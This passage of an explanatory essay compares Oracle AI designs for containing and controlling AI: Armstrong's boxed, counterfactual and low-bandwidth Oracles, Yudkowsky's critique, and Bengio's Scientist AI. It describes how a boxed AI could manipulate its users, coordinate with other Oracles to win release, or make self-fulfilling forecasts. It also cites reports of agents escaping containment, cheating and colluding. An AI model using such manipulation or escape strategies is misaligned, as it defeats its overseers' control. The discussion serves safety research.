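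All of this depends on the Oracles being independent, which is hard to arrange. Machines that learned from the same data will tend to make the same mistakes. Two hostile Oracles may also share an interest in being released, and each may be able to predict what the other will do, just as successive copies of a reset Oracle might predict each other. Giving them different designs and goals would help, but their operators would then have to confine several dangerous machines.

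## Is an Oracle safer than an AI that acts, and can it be built not to manipulate?

Armstrong calls Oracles "strictly safer", and probably the simplest explanation is that putting an AI in a box only takes options away from it. If engineers confine a general AI so that it can only answer questions, anything it can achieve by talking to people it could also have achieved by talking to them while free. The worst it can do is get out, which leaves everyone roughly where they would have been without the box. So the same AI should never be more dangerous in a box than outside it, and will usually be less dangerous.

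*Thinking inside the box* gives two further reasons in its conclusion. The first is that getting accurate answers and keeping the machine contained are easier problems than making a general AI safe. A team that could make a general AI safe could tell it to stay where it is and answer truthfully, but a team that could only build a safe Oracle still wouldn't know what goals to give a machine that acts. The second is that operators have more tools for controlling a boxed machine. They can reset it, detach its store of knowledge or erase an answer before anyone reads it, none of which would work on a program that has copied itself to many servers.

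In a forum post, *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, Armstrong argued jokingly that Hitler and Gandhi would want very different things from a general AI but would give an Oracle the same instruction, "Stay inside the box and answer questions accurately". One reader objected that both men could equally have agreed on "obey my commands", which is not a safe instruction. Another imagined a paperclip manufacturer who asks an Oracle how to make paperclips and gets the design for a machine that turns everything into them. When he asks for a method he would be willing to use, he gets the same design made to look harmless. To avoid this, an Oracle has to understand what its user wants, which is much of the difficulty in making a general AI safe.

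### Safer, but safe enough to build?

Comparing an Oracle with a general AI can't show that the Oracle is safe enough to build. If a general AI had a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe and a boxed version had a one in ten chance, the Oracle would be safer, but switching it on would still be reckless. The comparison also assumes that people would otherwise build the general AI. A company that thinks a general AI is too dangerous to build, but that a boxed one is safe enough, is choosing between building an Oracle and building neither.

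One reader of Armstrong's post argued that an Oracle able to make discoveries that humans can't would be a large step towards general AI, so working on Oracles could bring the danger closer. A defender of Oracles replied that people may not learn to make general AI safe in time, and that a safe Oracle could help them do it. People are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them, so a machine whose predictions they can check would suit them.

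Boxing one AI also does not protect against AIs that other people build. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) observed that an AI with weaker means of acting can do less for its owner, and that waiting for humans to carry out its advice is slow. A rival whose AI acts directly may overrun the owner, and the boxed AI might then truthfully say that releasing it is the only way to prevent this. Another commenter replied that if researchers can cooperate on safe AI at all, they can also agree to build only Oracles. That seems fair, but safety then depends on the agreement as well as the box, and any owner who falls behind can gain a lot by breaking the agreement. Some people in the field would therefore use an Oracle only for a few months, while nobody else had one, to find a more lasting solution. They think that leaving several organisations with Oracles for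 much longer would end in disaster.

### Does answering questions already require goals?

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to people who thought a machine that only answers questions needs no goals. He argued that such a machine needs goals to decide how to think. To find the few good answers among all possible strings of text, it must choose which problem-solving methods to use, what information to gather and how to improve its own program. Someone who glances at a watch and says "half past seven" doesn't notice wanting anything, but the reply depends on a brain and a watch that are highly organised for the purpose.

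A search powerful enough to produce superhuman answers might also find unintended ways to succeed. Yudkowsky imagines an Oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions, because it can answer those quickly and easily. Forbidding the Oracle to affect anything except through its answers doesn't help, since a running computer always disturbs its surroundings slightly. If the Oracle assigned infinite loss to any such effect, it would expect infinite loss from every option and couldn't use its goal to choose between them.

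Yudkowsky thinks building an Oracle requires much of the same work as building a general AI that shares human values. He doesn't claim it is impossible, so he disagrees with Armstrong mainly about how much easier the Oracle is. His argument shows that an Oracle needs a powerful search, but doesn't settle what the search covers. A chess program examines millions of positions, but distracting its opponent is never among its options because it searches only moves on the board. An Oracle that advises on economics has to model people, including those who read its answers, so it is much harder to exclude its users from the search.

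Even an Oracle that can only say "yes" or "no" could manipulate its users. Suppose it wants something they don't. It could answer honestly for years, until they trust it completely, while working out the plan that would best serve its aim. Any finite plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so the Oracle could pass its plan to a user who asks "is the first bit 1?", then "is the second?", and so on. Someone who wants a computer program from a yes-or-no Oracle would have reason to ask such questions. The argument assumes that the Oracle cares about what happens years later. If it cared only about its score on the present question, it would gain nothing from building trust.

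### A forecast that makes itself true

An Oracle can manipulate people even if it cares only about the accuracy of its present answer. Suppose a regulator asks one how likely a bank is to fail this year. Left alone, the bank fails with probability 30%, and publishing "30%" doesn't change that. But if the regulator publishes "95%", depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the run makes 95% the true figure. The Oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. For a forecast *p* that is correct once published, the expected penalty is

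*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of "30%" and 0.0475 for "95%", so the Oracle does better by causing the run, and it can do so without making a false forecast. The penalty is largest at 50% and shrinks as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%, which gives any Oracle with influence over events a reason to make them more predictable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual Oracle to remove this incentive. As in Armstrong's utility indifference scheme, a random device occasionally keeps an answer from its readers, which the paper calls an erasure. Otherwise, the system shuts the Oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. If *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the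 Oracle's answer, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* gives such a rule:

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

On average, this score is the height of the tangent to the curve *g* at *o*, measured at the expected value of *F*. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so the Oracle can do no better than to set *o* to the expected value of *F*. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the rule matches the squared penalty in the bank example, except for a term *F*² that the answer can't affect if nobody reads it.

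The Oracle therefore reports what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. For the bank, the two ways of scoring compare as follows.

| Forecast | Chance of failure if published | Expected penalty, scored on what happens | Expected penalty, scored only when unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.6325 |

The last column gives the penalty when an erasure happens. Making erasures rarer reduces both average penalties by the same factor, so "30%" remains the better answer. The Oracle also gains nothing by persuading someone to open the box, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the message.

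### What the counterfactual Oracle can't tell its users

The Oracle's answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be inaccurate once users do. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this in a small experiment, where a simple neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when its published forecast was 6.

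The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. It kept forecasting 6 for the company, though publishing that forecast would make the result 7.8. The only forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5. An Oracle scored on published forecasts would be rewarded for finding that number, but also for causing bank runs. The counterfactual design instead gives users a forecast of what would happen if no one read it, and they have to work out for themselves how publishing it will change the result.

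The design also depends on good measurements after an erasure. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test it even when they never see the answer, or there will be no result to check the Oracle's answer against. The automatic process must be tamper-proof. Users also must not put the same question to a second Oracle after an erasure. The first Oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. If that answer could cause a bank run, the first Oracle's forecast would have to take that into account. So a regulator whose forecast is erased during a banking crisis has to act without one.

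### Choosing from a list

The low-bandwidth Oracle can give answers that people both read and score. Its designers write a list *L* of permitted answers and leave out anything that might lead to its release. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the Oracle names the company whose shares will perform best over the next week. If the chosen company finishes in place *r*, the reward is

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1)

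where |*L*| is the number of companies. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

A list of permitted answers keeps out dangerous messages but not self-confirming forecasts. Suppose the Oracle can say only that a bank "survives" or "fails". If the Oracle stays silent, the bank survives 70% of the time. But if answering "fails" starts a run on the bank, that answer is right 95% of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle answers. They call such questions "top answer preserving", and users have to judge for themselves which ones qualify.

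In return, people can score the Oracle's answers themselves. For example, a foundation that wants to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed could fund the Oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation's judgement can be entirely subjective, with no written definition of success, because a sufficiently intelligent Oracle would work out what its judges value. It might also learn what merely impresses them, but a short list gives it little room to use that knowledge.

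Designers must reward an Oracle only for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are harmless on their own. Using several Oracles can bring this danger back. Suppose five bits is the longest message that designers are sure is safe, but a question needs a ten-bit answer, one of 1,024 possibilities. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second Oracle. But if they can only check the whole answer, each Oracle can supply half of a message that gets both released.

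Both designs allow for an Oracle of unlimited intelligence, but they depend on it pursuing the reward its designers defined. If it learned some other goal in training, the lack of reward for manipulation wouldn't deter it.

### A predictor with nothing at stake

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to prevent such goals from forming. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. To guard against hidden influence, users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or affects nothing. This is close to what a counterfactual Oracle predicts, but no answers are actually erased,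 so users would depend on the system to model its own absence correctly.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work on Oracles, including *Thinking inside the box*, as trying to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would instead train the machine inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues trace agency to intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the available ways to act. Armstrong's box restricts only the affordances, while Scientist AI is meant to restrict goal-directedness as well.

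The central component of LawZero's Scientist AI, the Predictor, learns from a fixed collection of data. Its trainers never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its predictions. They also separate claims from facts in the data. If a chairman said his bank was sound, the data record that he said so but leave open whether it was true. The Predictor should then learn to explain what people say without adopting their aims. *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, whose developers train them to please people, which in effect teaches them to choose outputs for their consequences.

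The bank example shows how this differs from Armstrong's designs. Both "30%" and "95%" would be correct if published, and the Predictor can report this without favoring either. Separate code then chooses between them by explicit rules, such as preferring the safer forecast. Somebody could still write a bad rule, but people could inspect it.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor:

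P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

They group possible Predictors by training score. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious plot would require many coordinated false reports that something is harmless. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the plot's success. Nobody has measured either number for a working system.

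This partly answers Yudkowsky, because the Predictor doesn't choose what data to gather and its training doesn't reward it for steering events. But training is a powerful search, and it might produce a system with a hidden goal that still explains itself coherently. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that such a system would have to either reveal its goal in its explanations or make a pattern of errors that training penalises.

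The proof also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. It measures danger by what the data imply, so it doesn't protect against hazards the data don't reveal. The proposal specifies what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't yet include a complete method for doing it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design differ significantly from the standard way of training leading models, which makes them harder for companies to adopt.

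### Oracles in a world of agents

Most leading developers are moving away from Oracles and towards AIs that act. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were increasingly focused on agents that plan and act across almost any task a person can do. As the commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued, developers are under pressure to build agents because an adviser that waits for people is slower and less useful than a machine that does the work. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio reviews recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together on goals nobody had given them.

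Scientist AI is still at the research stage. Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing it, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail for existing commercial models.

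As a guardrail, the Predictor would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action, such as installing software, would cause harm. Ordinary code would block the action if the risk was too high. The Predictor would still be a kind of Oracle, but no human would have to read its answer before the agent acts. It would therefore have one less person to persuade, but that person might also have noticed that something was wrong. The agent might also describe its plan misleadingly to get it approved, and the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover questions designed to deceive the Predictor.
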